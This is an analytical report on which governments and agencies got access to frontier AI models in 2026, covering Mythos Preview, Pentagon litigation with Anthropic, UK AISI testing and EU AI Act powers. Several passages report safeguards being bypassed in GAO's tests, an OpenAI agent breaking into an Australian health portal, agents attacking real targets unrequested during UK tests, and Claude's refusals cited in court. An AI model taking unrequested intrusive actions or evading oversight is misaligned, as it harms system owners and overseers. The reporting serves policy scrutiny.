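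The NSA was already using Mythos Preview, according to two unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. CISA did not have the model, according to two sources in Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*. An Anthropic official said the company had briefed CISA and the Commerce Department on what the model could do. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, was reportedly testing the model.

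On 28 April Barbaccia said that no federal agency had deployed Mythos and that he had seen only evaluations of it, according to CyberScoop's *Federal CIO cautious on Anthropic's Mythos despite planned rollout* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the reports that the NSA was using it. He may have meant routine use on civilian networks, or he may not have known what an intelligence agency was doing. The reports of NSA use gained support in May, when US officials said that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had authorised the agency to continue using an advanced Anthropic model, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a *New York Times* article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

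Many civilian technology chiefs were still waiting in early June. Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026) cites five unnamed people who said ONCD had not properly briefed agencies on getting or using the model. One of them described a "general prohibition" on dealing further with Anthropic, which had held its own briefings for agency technology chiefs in early May.

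Officials were then discussing a plan for CISA to scan other agencies' networks with Mythos, and a White House official called agency access "imminent", according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026). By mid-June, about two months after the first recipients got access, CISA had full access too, according to a US official and a second unnamed person in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. The official added that ONCD had not yet set clear parameters for using the model. CISA's staff might not have known, for example, whether they could run it on another agency's network. The June export controls on Mythos 5 did not cover Mythos Preview.

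### Which agencies had which kind of access

Most of this account relies on anonymous sources. The NSA did not respond to Axios, and CISA declined to comment. The on-the-record statements, all from officials who set policy, are OMB's denial, Barbaccia's remarks, and comments by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, about why the government needed to study the model.

Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, gave a second-hand account of the NSA's work with Mythos on 11 June. He said the agency's director had told him that the model penetrated within hours almost all the classified systems it was tried on. No government agency had publicly confirmed this, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. US officials described a controlled exercise in which the model found flaws quickly but did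 not exploit them, according to TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*. Such an exercise counts as both test access and use access, because it measures the model's skill and gives the government a list of flaws to repair.

| Agency | Type of access to Mythos Preview | Route | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Use; any formal testing is unknown | Project Glasswing, then a classified contract that was being finalised in May | By April 2026 | Unnamed sources in Axios and The Philadelphia Inquirer |
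| CAISI | Test | Unknown, though its agreement with Anthropic allows testing | By April 2026 | Earlier reports cited by Axios |
| CISA | Full access; actual use unknown | Unknown | June 2026, after none in April | Unnamed sources in Axios and Defense One |
| Treasury | Unknown; it asked for access | Talks with Anthropic | Asked by April 2026 | Axios and CyberScoop |
| Energy | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |
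| Health, financial and consumer regulators, such as the Food and Drug Administration, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |

Some agencies listed as unknown may have had Mythos Preview, since Anthropic did not name most recipients. Their experts may also have worked on the model without their agency receiving it. Energy Department laboratories and the National Institutes of Health belong to CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce, so their staff could have helped test it. That would not have let the Energy Department use the model to look for flaws in the electrical grid. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that an administration official gave this use as one reason the department wanted Anthropic's tools.

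### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk a month before Mythos Preview appeared. The label lets the department keep a company's products out of its contracts, including subcontractors' work.

The dispute was about the terms of use. Anthropic had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). When they renegotiated in early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation in late February and issued the formal determination on 3 March. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop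 using Anthropic's tools within six months.

Michael has given the clearest official explanation of how the department could ban the company and still want its model. He said that Anthropic would not be a vendor to the department but that Mythos and similar models were in "a different category", according to MeriTalk. The government was using them "to figure out what they can do" and to find and patch flaws in its own systems. Studying the models' abilities is compatible with the ban because it requires only test access. Using them to repair government systems is harder to reconcile with the ban, because it makes an agency dependent on a supplier whose reliability the Pentagon questioned.

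In May, officials described a contract that would let the NSA keep using Anthropic's products. It left out the phrase "any lawful use" and would bar the use of the model on Americans' data. The White House wanted the contract to be a template for agreements with other companies. White House officials reportedly thought the Pentagon's broader wording was unnecessary for spy agencies, which already face strict limits on gathering information about Americans. One part of the government was prepared to accept a limit much like one that another part had rejected. Neither side has publicly confirmed signing the contract.

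The Pentagon also kept using Claude. In late April it still had the model in highly sensitive systems, on older contract terms and without the latest updates, according to Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026). The department had given itself six months to replace the tools, which helps explain the continued use.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August a federal court in California ruled for the company under one of them. The court found that the designation was invalid under the statute and was an unconstitutional attempt to punish Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other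 law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

The courts reached different results mainly because they read the two laws differently. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic lacked a bad motive, but it held that the 2018 law doesn't require one. It asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The court accepted the Pentagon's concern that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent.

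Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, according to a 15 October report (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, citing the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos as an example of what the government could lose by excluding the company (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was therefore still undecided on that date, and the designation still stood.

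The surviving designation covers the Defense Department's supply chain, so it does not by itself prevent CISA or the Treasury from using Claude. But a contractor that uses Claude in military work could break its contract. It is not publicly known whether the NSA still uses Mythos, or under what legal arrangement.

### Why agencies were left out

Anthropic chose the first recipients when it decided who joined Project Glasswing. It briefed CISA but reportedly did not give it the model. There is no public account of whether CISA asked for access in early April or what answer it got. Anthropic's choice is a weaker explanation for who had access over the following two months, when the company was negotiating with the White House over access for civilian agencies. Anthropic also wanted to add about 70 companies to the roughly 50 organisations that had the model by late April, but the White House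 opposed that plan, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

The procurement dispute fits the pattern poorly. If the supply chain designation had determined access, the NSA should have lost the model and CISA should have been free to get it, because Anthropic could still do business outside the Pentagon in April while its court case continued. The president's separate order to drop Anthropic's tools is a better explanation, because it also applied to civilian agencies. Officials at CISA or the Treasury would have had good reason to hesitate before acquiring a new model from a company whose products the president had told agencies to remove. The White House seems to have recognised the problem, since in late April it was discussing guidance that could relax OMB's instruction not to use Anthropic.

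Security clearances explain even less, since Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to dozens of private organisations and so evidently did not reserve it for people cleared to see government secrets. Clearances and classified networks matter more when an agency wants to use a model on secret information, and the obstacle then can be hardware. In May, the CIA, the NSA and other agencies could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified cloud networks, which lacked the Nvidia chips those versions needed. Mythos could run on older chips. The White House approved a secret $9 billion request for computing equipment, but Congress still had to approve it. The NSA also needed its own agreement with OpenAI, because the company's Pentagon contract did not cover the agency.

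Staff losses may have delayed CISA's access to the model. The agency had lost more than a third of its workforce, and the administration proposed cutting up to $707 million more from its budget. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that CISA had also lost nearly all its senior career officials and had not had a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office. An agency in that condition may be slow to request a new tool and learn to use it. But CISA got the model in June with no reported recovery in staff, so the cuts had not made access impossible. Axios could not establish whether they had contributed to the delay.

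White House direction best explains the delay after April. OMB and ONCD were coordinating civilian access, while Wiles personally authorised the NSA to continue. CISA got access after the White House had discussed it. The evidence is limited, because the claim of a "general prohibition" comes from one unnamed person, and another told Defense One that ONCD had lobbied for wider access in some cases. ONCD did not respond to a request for comment. It may have blocked some agencies on purpose, or it may have failed to decide while agencies waited for its permission.

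### What an agency without access can do

An agency can prepare for AI-assisted attacks without access to the model that might make them possible. Some federal technology chiefs worked with software companies to hear about flaws sooner, install patches faster and automate more of the repairs. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), from California's cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC), gave state bodies similar advice and also told them to protect important accounts and divide networks so that an intruder cannot easily move through them. These steps help against any attacker, but they don't show an agency which of its own flaws the new model would find.

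An agency can also test models that are already on sale. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without the developers' knowledge. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 18 November 2026, reports that two of the chatbots provided information for a bomb attack intended to cause mass casualties and the other two provided information for attacks on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours of testing. All four chatbots' safeguards reacted, for example by refusing requests or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them. GAO withheld its prompts and methods, and did not disclose which chatbot provided which information.

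GAO's tests show that a determined user could get dangerous help from widely available chatbots. They are much weaker evidence of how often this would happen or which chatbot is safest. GAO tested each chatbot once, on one of two scenarios, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that readers should not compare the companies, according to MeriTalk (2026).

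GAO judged the plans "largely viable" after consulting experts and visiting sites. Some plans contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps and a date when the expected event was not taking place, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). The investigators also relied partly on outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. OpenAI complained that the report did not always separate these contributions from ChatGPT's. GAO replied that ChatGPT had still provided information that someone could use in an attack.

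GAO's claim about speed has the least support. It said the chatbots could turn existing information into a workable plan within hours instead of weeks or months. But it did not give a similar team the same task with only a search engine, so the tests did not measure uplift. When Anthropic raised this, GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work.

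The companies also argued that their products had improved since the spring. OpenAI said it ran the requests behind 325 of the responses through GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers. GAO did not verify this. A fairer test would also let investigators look for new ways around Astra's safeguards.

Because GAO tested covertly, it did not need the companies' cooperation and, unlike CAISI, had no access to lose by embarrassing them. A company that doesn't know about a test also can't give the tester special treatment. But GAO could examine only finished products with their safeguards on, and it published its findings about six months after the tests. A health regulator could covertly test a public chatbot that gives medical advice, but it could not have tested Mythos Preview this way, because Anthropic did not sell the model to the public.

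### The case for few recipients

Every new recipient of a dangerous model adds staff, contractors and computer accounts that someone could misuse. Within weeks of Mythos Preview's launch, three unauthorized people had reportedly reached the model through an outside vendor's systems. According to Cal-CSIC, Anthropic said it had cut off their access and knew of no other such problem. Intruders could gain more from Mythos Preview than from a model built for chatting, because it can help them break into other networks.

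The White House made a second argument for a short list when it opposed adding 70 companies. Officials worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve them all, and that the government could end up competing with them for the model. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that computing power was a constraint, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Neither side published figures that would settle the matter.

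Giving only a few organisations access to the model can still protect many others. If a software company uses it to find and fix a flaw in a widely used operating system, a rural hospital benefits by installing the patch, without needing access itself. About 50 organisations had the model by late April, including some operators of critical infrastructure, so leaving CISA out did not leave the whole country undefended. But a patch for common software does not fix a hospital's old medical equipment or a badly configured connection to a water company's pumps. Someone has to examine those systems directly or warn their owners what to look for, and security teams at banks, hospitals and utilities have often looked to CISA for such warnings.

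The security argument is therefore much stronger against adding 70 companies than against adding CISA. Adding one more government agency increases the risk of a leak by a fairly small amount, and that agency could share its findings with thousands of organisations without giving them the model. Under the plan for CISA to scan other agencies' networks, CISA would have had access to the model and the other agencies would have received the results. Access for each department's technology staff is harder to justify on the same grounds, especially if CISA can do the scanning for them.

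The benefit to CISA also depends on what it can do with the results. Someone has to confirm that each flaw is real, decide how urgent it is and arrange a repair without shutting down a service that people need. One of Defense One's unnamed sources warned that Mythos was no "magical silver bullet" for this reason, and CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, made a similar point. A model that finds thousands of flaws could overwhelm an agency that has lost a third of its staff, unless the government also pays for people to deal with those flaws.

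Regulators such as bank supervisors don't have to run Mythos to ask whether a bank could withstand it, but they do need to know roughly what the model can do and how quickly. CAISI or the NSA could brief them on this, which would be much less risky than giving them accounts. There is no public evidence that the health, financial or consumer regulators received such a briefing in the spring of 2026.

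## Access across national borders

A government that wants to test a foreign company's model needs the company's agreement. In practice, it also needs the company's own government not to object. Britain had been testing American models for about two years, relying on companies' goodwill, when news emerged in September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them.

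### How Britain gets American models

UK AISI usually gets American models directly from their developers, under the voluntary agreements described earlier. In April 2024 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, agreed that their institutes would develop a common approach to testing, according to IET's *US and UK sign landmark agreement to improve safety of AI*. They planned at least one joint test, on a model that the public could already use. That year the institutes also tested two models together before release, but they still depended on the developers to supply the models.

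The arrangement helped Britain in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. About a week after the announcement, ministers cited UK AISI's own tests as they warned company leaders about the model's skill at cyberattacks in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026).

The NSA's British counterparts have said they too had access to Mythos Preview through UK AISI, Axios reported that month. Axios did not name them, but the NSA's closest British equivalent is GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency that includes the National Cyber Security Centre. It's unclear whether the institute ran tests and passed on the results, or whether intelligence staff used the model for their own work. If they used it themselves, British intelligence staff may have had access to an American model about two months before CISA got full access.

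A company that gives a British research institute access to a model may also be giving access to a foreign intelligence service, even if a friendly one. That possibility matters to the US government as well as the British government.

Britain had early test access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but lost access to the finished models when US export controls cut off foreign users. On 16 June, with the controls already in force, a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. Britain asked for an exemption, but an unnamed source gave it "zero chance", according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The controls ended for everyone two weeks later.

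Over the summer, access to restricted releases also began to look less certain. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reported that developers' lists of trusted partners would need explicit US government approval, although a White House official denied that the government approves releases. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika in *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

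### The request of September 2026

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for a group of approved American organisations, but UK AISI did not get access. The first reports treated this as the company's choice, and Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, wrote that Anthropic had "declined" to submit the model. According to Minval Politika, some British officials already suspected that an American request was behind it, but they had no confirmation. Anthropic said only that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

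On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had made the request because it wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from ONCD, the White House cyber office, according to Politico's account as given in Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request itself is therefore fairly well established, though nobody has published its wording or said when ONCD made it.

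It is less clear which models the companies withheld. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) connects the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. The Reuters and Bloomberg accounts don't name them. Kelly also says this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, but neither company had answered his request for confirmation when he published.

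The evidence is much stronger for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 than for any of the September 22 models. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1. Public evidence shows that the White House asked OpenAI to withhold models, but not that OpenAI did so. OpenAI declined to comment.

British officials publicly played the matter down. They said they were working closely with the US government, and a British government statement named OpenAI and Anthropic among the institute's continuing partners. De Zoete pointed out that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. He wrote that the institute's relationships let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

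That is a reasonable standard for an institute that can't test everything, but Mythos 5.1 is an important model to test. Anthropic presented it as its most advanced model for biology and cybersecurity, two of the subjects that UK AISI most needs to follow. A government source told the *Financial Times* that national security officials privately feared this was the start of a trend in which the institute would no longer get the most advanced models.

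The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites two outsiders who drew opposite lessons. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Preston Byrne, a lawyer, suggested that Britain might get American software earlier if it regulated online speech less. A British testing law might have helped if Anthropic had preferred not to cooperate. It would help less when the company's own government has asked it to hold the model back, because the company would have to go against one government or the other.

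### Whether this was standing policy

The senior US official defended the request by saying "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That claim is hard to accept without some qualification, given UK AISI's record in 2026.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Did UK AISI have it before launch? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April, restricted | Yes, according to UK AISI | UK AISI describes its test as pre-deployment |
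| Fable 5 | 9 June | Yes | Minister's statement in the House of Lords |
| Opus 5 | July | Yes | Anthropic's system card |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, restricted | No | De Zoete's letter |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes | Cabinet Office and de Zoete |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not | Kelly |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September | Unclear | Kelly links them to the request; OpenAI declined to comment |
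| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | Yes | OpenAI |

Astra is the most useful test of the official's claim because it came out two days after Mythos 5.1. The Cabinet Office told ITPro that UK AISI had tested Astra before its public release. If the policy was to keep every new frontier model from foreign testers until launch, it was not followed for Astra.

But the official may have meant only that the US government goes first. Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra for review under the June order. If American testers finished with it in August, OpenAI could have passed it to UK AISI before the launch and still followed the policy. The same could be true of Fable 5 and Opus 5. Nobody has published when each government received these models, so there's no way to check.

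The handling of Mythos 5.1 is harder to explain with an American-first rule. Anthropic had given the model to American organisations by 1 September, and UK AISI apparently still lacked it when Politico published more than three weeks later. Either the US review continued long after the launch or the government was waiting for something else, such as repairs to its own systems, which could take months.

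Bloomberg called the request a change in US policy. The likeliest reading is probably that the administration had come to prefer testing first, applied this preference unevenly, and later described it as a rule. The official's statement might also be accurate for models submitted under the unpublished August framework.

### Britain regains access

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that Washington had dropped the request after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Narayan announced the next day that Britain had kept its pre-release access to the most powerful models. He credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

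Accounts differ on what the administration reversed. According to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, American developers can now give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Bloomberg reports that they no longer need White House approval first. Under either account, American agencies could still get each model a few days before Britain. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the *Telegraph* included Google DeepMind among the companies whose models UK AISI could test again, though reports of the September request had named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

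OpenAI said that UK AISI has since tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber. The institute also plans to test other companies' models on the same simulated network, according to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026), but these may already be on sale. As of early December 2026, no one had publicly confirmed that Anthropic had given the institute another unreleased model.

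Narayan himself was cautious about how long the arrangement would last, saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, had already written in July that it was unclear whether and on what terms Britain would have access to advanced AI.

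The problem also affects the use of the models. Narayan said two government pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weaknesses, and he set up a task force to protect government systems. If the United States restricted exports again, Britain could lose the tools for that work as well as its chance to test the next model.

### The European Union and other countries

Britain is unusual in having a public record of tests on named, unreleased American models. No comparable record exists for the EU AI Office or for government bodies in Japan, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Korea or India. Some of them may have had early access privately, since developers don't have to announce it. But they could not have been among the first recipients of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic gave only to American organisations.

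Unlike UK AISI, the EU AI Office has legal power to demand information or examine a model on the European market, but that is different from having a copy weeks before release. When the US restricted Anthropic's models in June, the European Commission called security a common concern and warned against discriminating between partners, according to Minval Politika. Britain's request for an exemption is the clearest known case of a foreign government asking Washington for access and getting no special treatment. There is no public record of any of the other countries making a similar request and being refused.

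Australia's experience shows why a country might want more than a report published after a model's launch. In September, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June and gained access to files. Testing by Australia might not have prevented this, particularly if the agent was still in training. But the country had to deal with the consequences of a system its officials may never have examined. The Canadian and British governments and the European Commission have also recently suffered AI-assisted cyberattacks, according to RFJ.

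Singapore's AI Safety Institute contributed questions to the August 2026 double-blind test of a Google model. The test hid each side's secrets from the other. A foreign institute could use the same method to measure an unreleased model without holding a copy. That might answer some of the US government's concerns about leaks, though the method is harder to apply to long cyber tests.

### What the network of institutes shares

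Many of these countries already cooperate through an international network of government testing bodies, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States; India was not one of them.

The network's members mainly share testing methods. In their first joint exercise, they tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights were already public, and compared how differences in their methods affected the results. The comparison is useful because small choices, such as how to phrase a question or grade an answer, can change a model's score. Members can also test in languages that an American or British team might neglect. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in another language, such as Korean.

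Membership does not entitle an institute to models that another member has received. The developer owns the model, and an institute that receives it early may have promised not to pass it on. If UK AISI finds a new method of getting past a model's safeguards, it could warn the Japanese institute to look for the same weakness. But to check whether the method works on an unreleased American model, the Japanese testers would have to ask the developer for access.

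Shared methods also make the institutes less independent. If CAISI and UK AISI both use the same faulty test, their agreement is weak evidence that their results are correct. The network is therefore most useful when its members agree on how to report results but keep some of their own questions and techniques.

### Should the United States test first?

The American case for getting access before other countries is strongest for models that are very good at finding software flaws. Suppose a new model can find a way into software that runs American power stations. If the US government gets the model two weeks before anyone abroad, it can warn the operators while few people are able to find the same flaw. Each additional tester is also another place the model could leak from. Washington has some reason to worry about UK AISI, because agents in its July tests attacked real targets for days before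 staff noticed.

This argument doesn't justify withholding a model from UK AISI until its public launch. Criminals can also use the model from launch day, so keeping British testers away until then gives American systems no extra protection. Withholding makes more sense for a model like Mythos 5.1, which is available only to selected organisations. Even then, a leak from a British institute may not be the main danger. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's former chief scientist, told the *Guardian* that the AI companies themselves lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

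A second team is useful because it may find what the first one missed. If two teams each have an independent 60% chance of finding a serious fault, at least one will find it 84% of the time. The gain is smaller if the teams use similar methods, but it can still be substantial, as UK AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks show.

The public would lose even more than the developer. CAISI has stopped publishing reports on individual models and the NSA's framework is secret, while UK AISI still publishes detailed results. If the US government tests a model and keeps the findings to itself, a British bank or an American hospital has no government test results to read. UK AISI is not fully independent, since it relies on American companies for models and, after September, on the US government's tolerance. But it answers to a different government, which has its own reasons to want accurate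 findings about a model that could be used against it.

The two aims conflict much less if the American head start is short. If a developer had a model ready two weeks before launch, US agencies could have it alone for the first four days and UK AISI could join them for the remaining ten. If the Americans had to finish first, a ten-day US review would leave UK AISI only four days. UK AISI had about that long with GPT-6.2 Astra, which was enough for 12 runs on the institute's hardest network. It would be too short for some of the long evasion tests that the institute failed to complete on the original Astra.

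Washington could also ask for limits on who in Britain uses the model. UK AISI could agree to keep an unreleased model on its own test systems and share only the results with GCHQ until US agencies had finished their repairs. Britain's security services would lose some early use of the model, but UK AISI could still test it. The United States would also get the results, from a team with a much larger budget than CAISI's.

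## Laws that can require access, information or audits

A few laws require developers to hand over information, undergo audits or, in the European Union, open a model to government testers. The EU's AI Act is the strongest. Some American states require disclosure or audits, but no federal law requires developers to let the government test their models. In June 2026 the US government instead used its power over exports to stop foreigners from using two Anthropic models, and Anthropic shut the models down for everyone.

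### The European Union's powers

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters. Its strictest duties apply to developers of models with *systemic risk*, which are the most advanced models and others with a similar impact. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* puts the cost of such training at tens of millions of euros. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a developer, so a Chinese company that offers an open-weight model with systemic risk in Europe has the same duties as OpenAI.

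These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, providers have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has three main powers, and its AI Office handles most of the enforcement.

| Power | What triggers it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91, information | The Commission needs to check compliance, or its scientific panel makes a justified request | Supply documents and answers |
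| Article 92, evaluation | The information is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating systemic risk | Give access to the model |
| Article 93, measures | The developer has broken the rules, or the model poses a serious systemic risk | Comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer for the technical documents the Act requires it to keep, along with anything else the Commission needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and set a deadline. For example, it could ask for the results of a developer's biological tests and the reasons the developer considered the remaining risk acceptable.

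Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office test a model itself if a developer's answers aren't enough. The office can also test a model without waiting for a poor answer if it is investigating systemic risk, particularly after a formal warning from the scientific panel. In both cases, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

Article 92 mentions access through an online connection or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, specifies that the Commission can ask for the weights, access to the computers that run the model and permission to change the model's state while testing it. The Commission can demand everything that the developer's employees can see. CAISI and UK AISI are not known to have had this much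 access to any unreleased model.

The regulation also deals with several practical problems testers have had elsewhere. The Commission can set a minimum connection speed, and the developer may not impose limits that seriously hinder the test. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of the testers' activity, so that the developer can't learn their questions.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation, and the developer being tested can object to an expert. The Commission has to consider whether the experts have had contracts with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months, but such contracts don't automatically exclude them. This rule could be awkward to apply, because people who know how to test frontier models have often learned by working with the companies that make them.

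Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer that refuses to give information or access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to misleading answers and to breaches of the Act's other rules for these models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a ceiling of 1% for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for a company as large as Alphabet, Google's parent. The €15 million limit is the higher of the two only for companies with turnover below €500 million.

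### Can the Commission demand an unreleased model?

The Commission ordinarily probably can't use Article 92 of the EU AI Act to demand access to a model that exists only in a developer's laboratory. Article 92 doesn't mention release, but it applies to a "general-purpose AI model", and the Act's definition of that term excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97* reproduces that definition. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before a model's release.

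The best argument on the other side is that some of the Act's duties begin before release. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, and it may learn this before training ends. It must also assess risks from the model's development. The Commission relies on these duties to argue that parts of the Act apply during development, and the AI Office expects talks with developers to start early in that period.

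A duty to assess a model before release does not by itself require the developer to give the model to the government. The Commission has a good case for demanding documents that show whether a developer carried out the assessment. It could also argue for access to the model itself, because Article 92 allows evaluations to check compliance with any obligation under the Act. But the definition would still be an obstacle, and there is no known court ruling on the point.

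"Before release" also has a narrower meaning in EU law than in most American discussions. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for use in the EU in the course of business, even free of charge. If a developer gives a new model to one bank in Frankfurt in a restricted release, the model is probably on the market, and the Commission could demand access months before the public gets it. If the developer gives it only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, the Commission would need another argument for demanding access.

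The EU AI Act arguably applies to a model before release if the developer already uses it in Europe. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that the Act covers AI systems supplied "for own use in the Union", which could include a coding assistant that a developer gives to its staff in Dublin. Pistillo treats the question as open, partly because the Act exempts systems made solely for scientific research. The question matters because a company can use a model for a long time before selling it, as OpenAI did when it had GPT-4 internally for six months.

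The Commission's position is that different stages of a model's development count as the same model. It could therefore argue that it already has the right to examine an unreleased version if that version is only a later stage of a model already on sale. A developer would probably reply that a version with much greater abilities is a new product.

The July regulation gives the Commission a new power to order interim measures before formal proceedings begin, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. These measures include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market", which could cover a launch as well as continued sales. But a developer might challenge the rule in court, because the Act required the Commission to write detailed procedures for evaluations and fines and did not mention new powers over releases.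 Stopping a launch would also not, by itself, give testers access to the model.

### The code of practice

Most leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, have signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Meta has not signed. The code goes further than the Act on outside testing before release.

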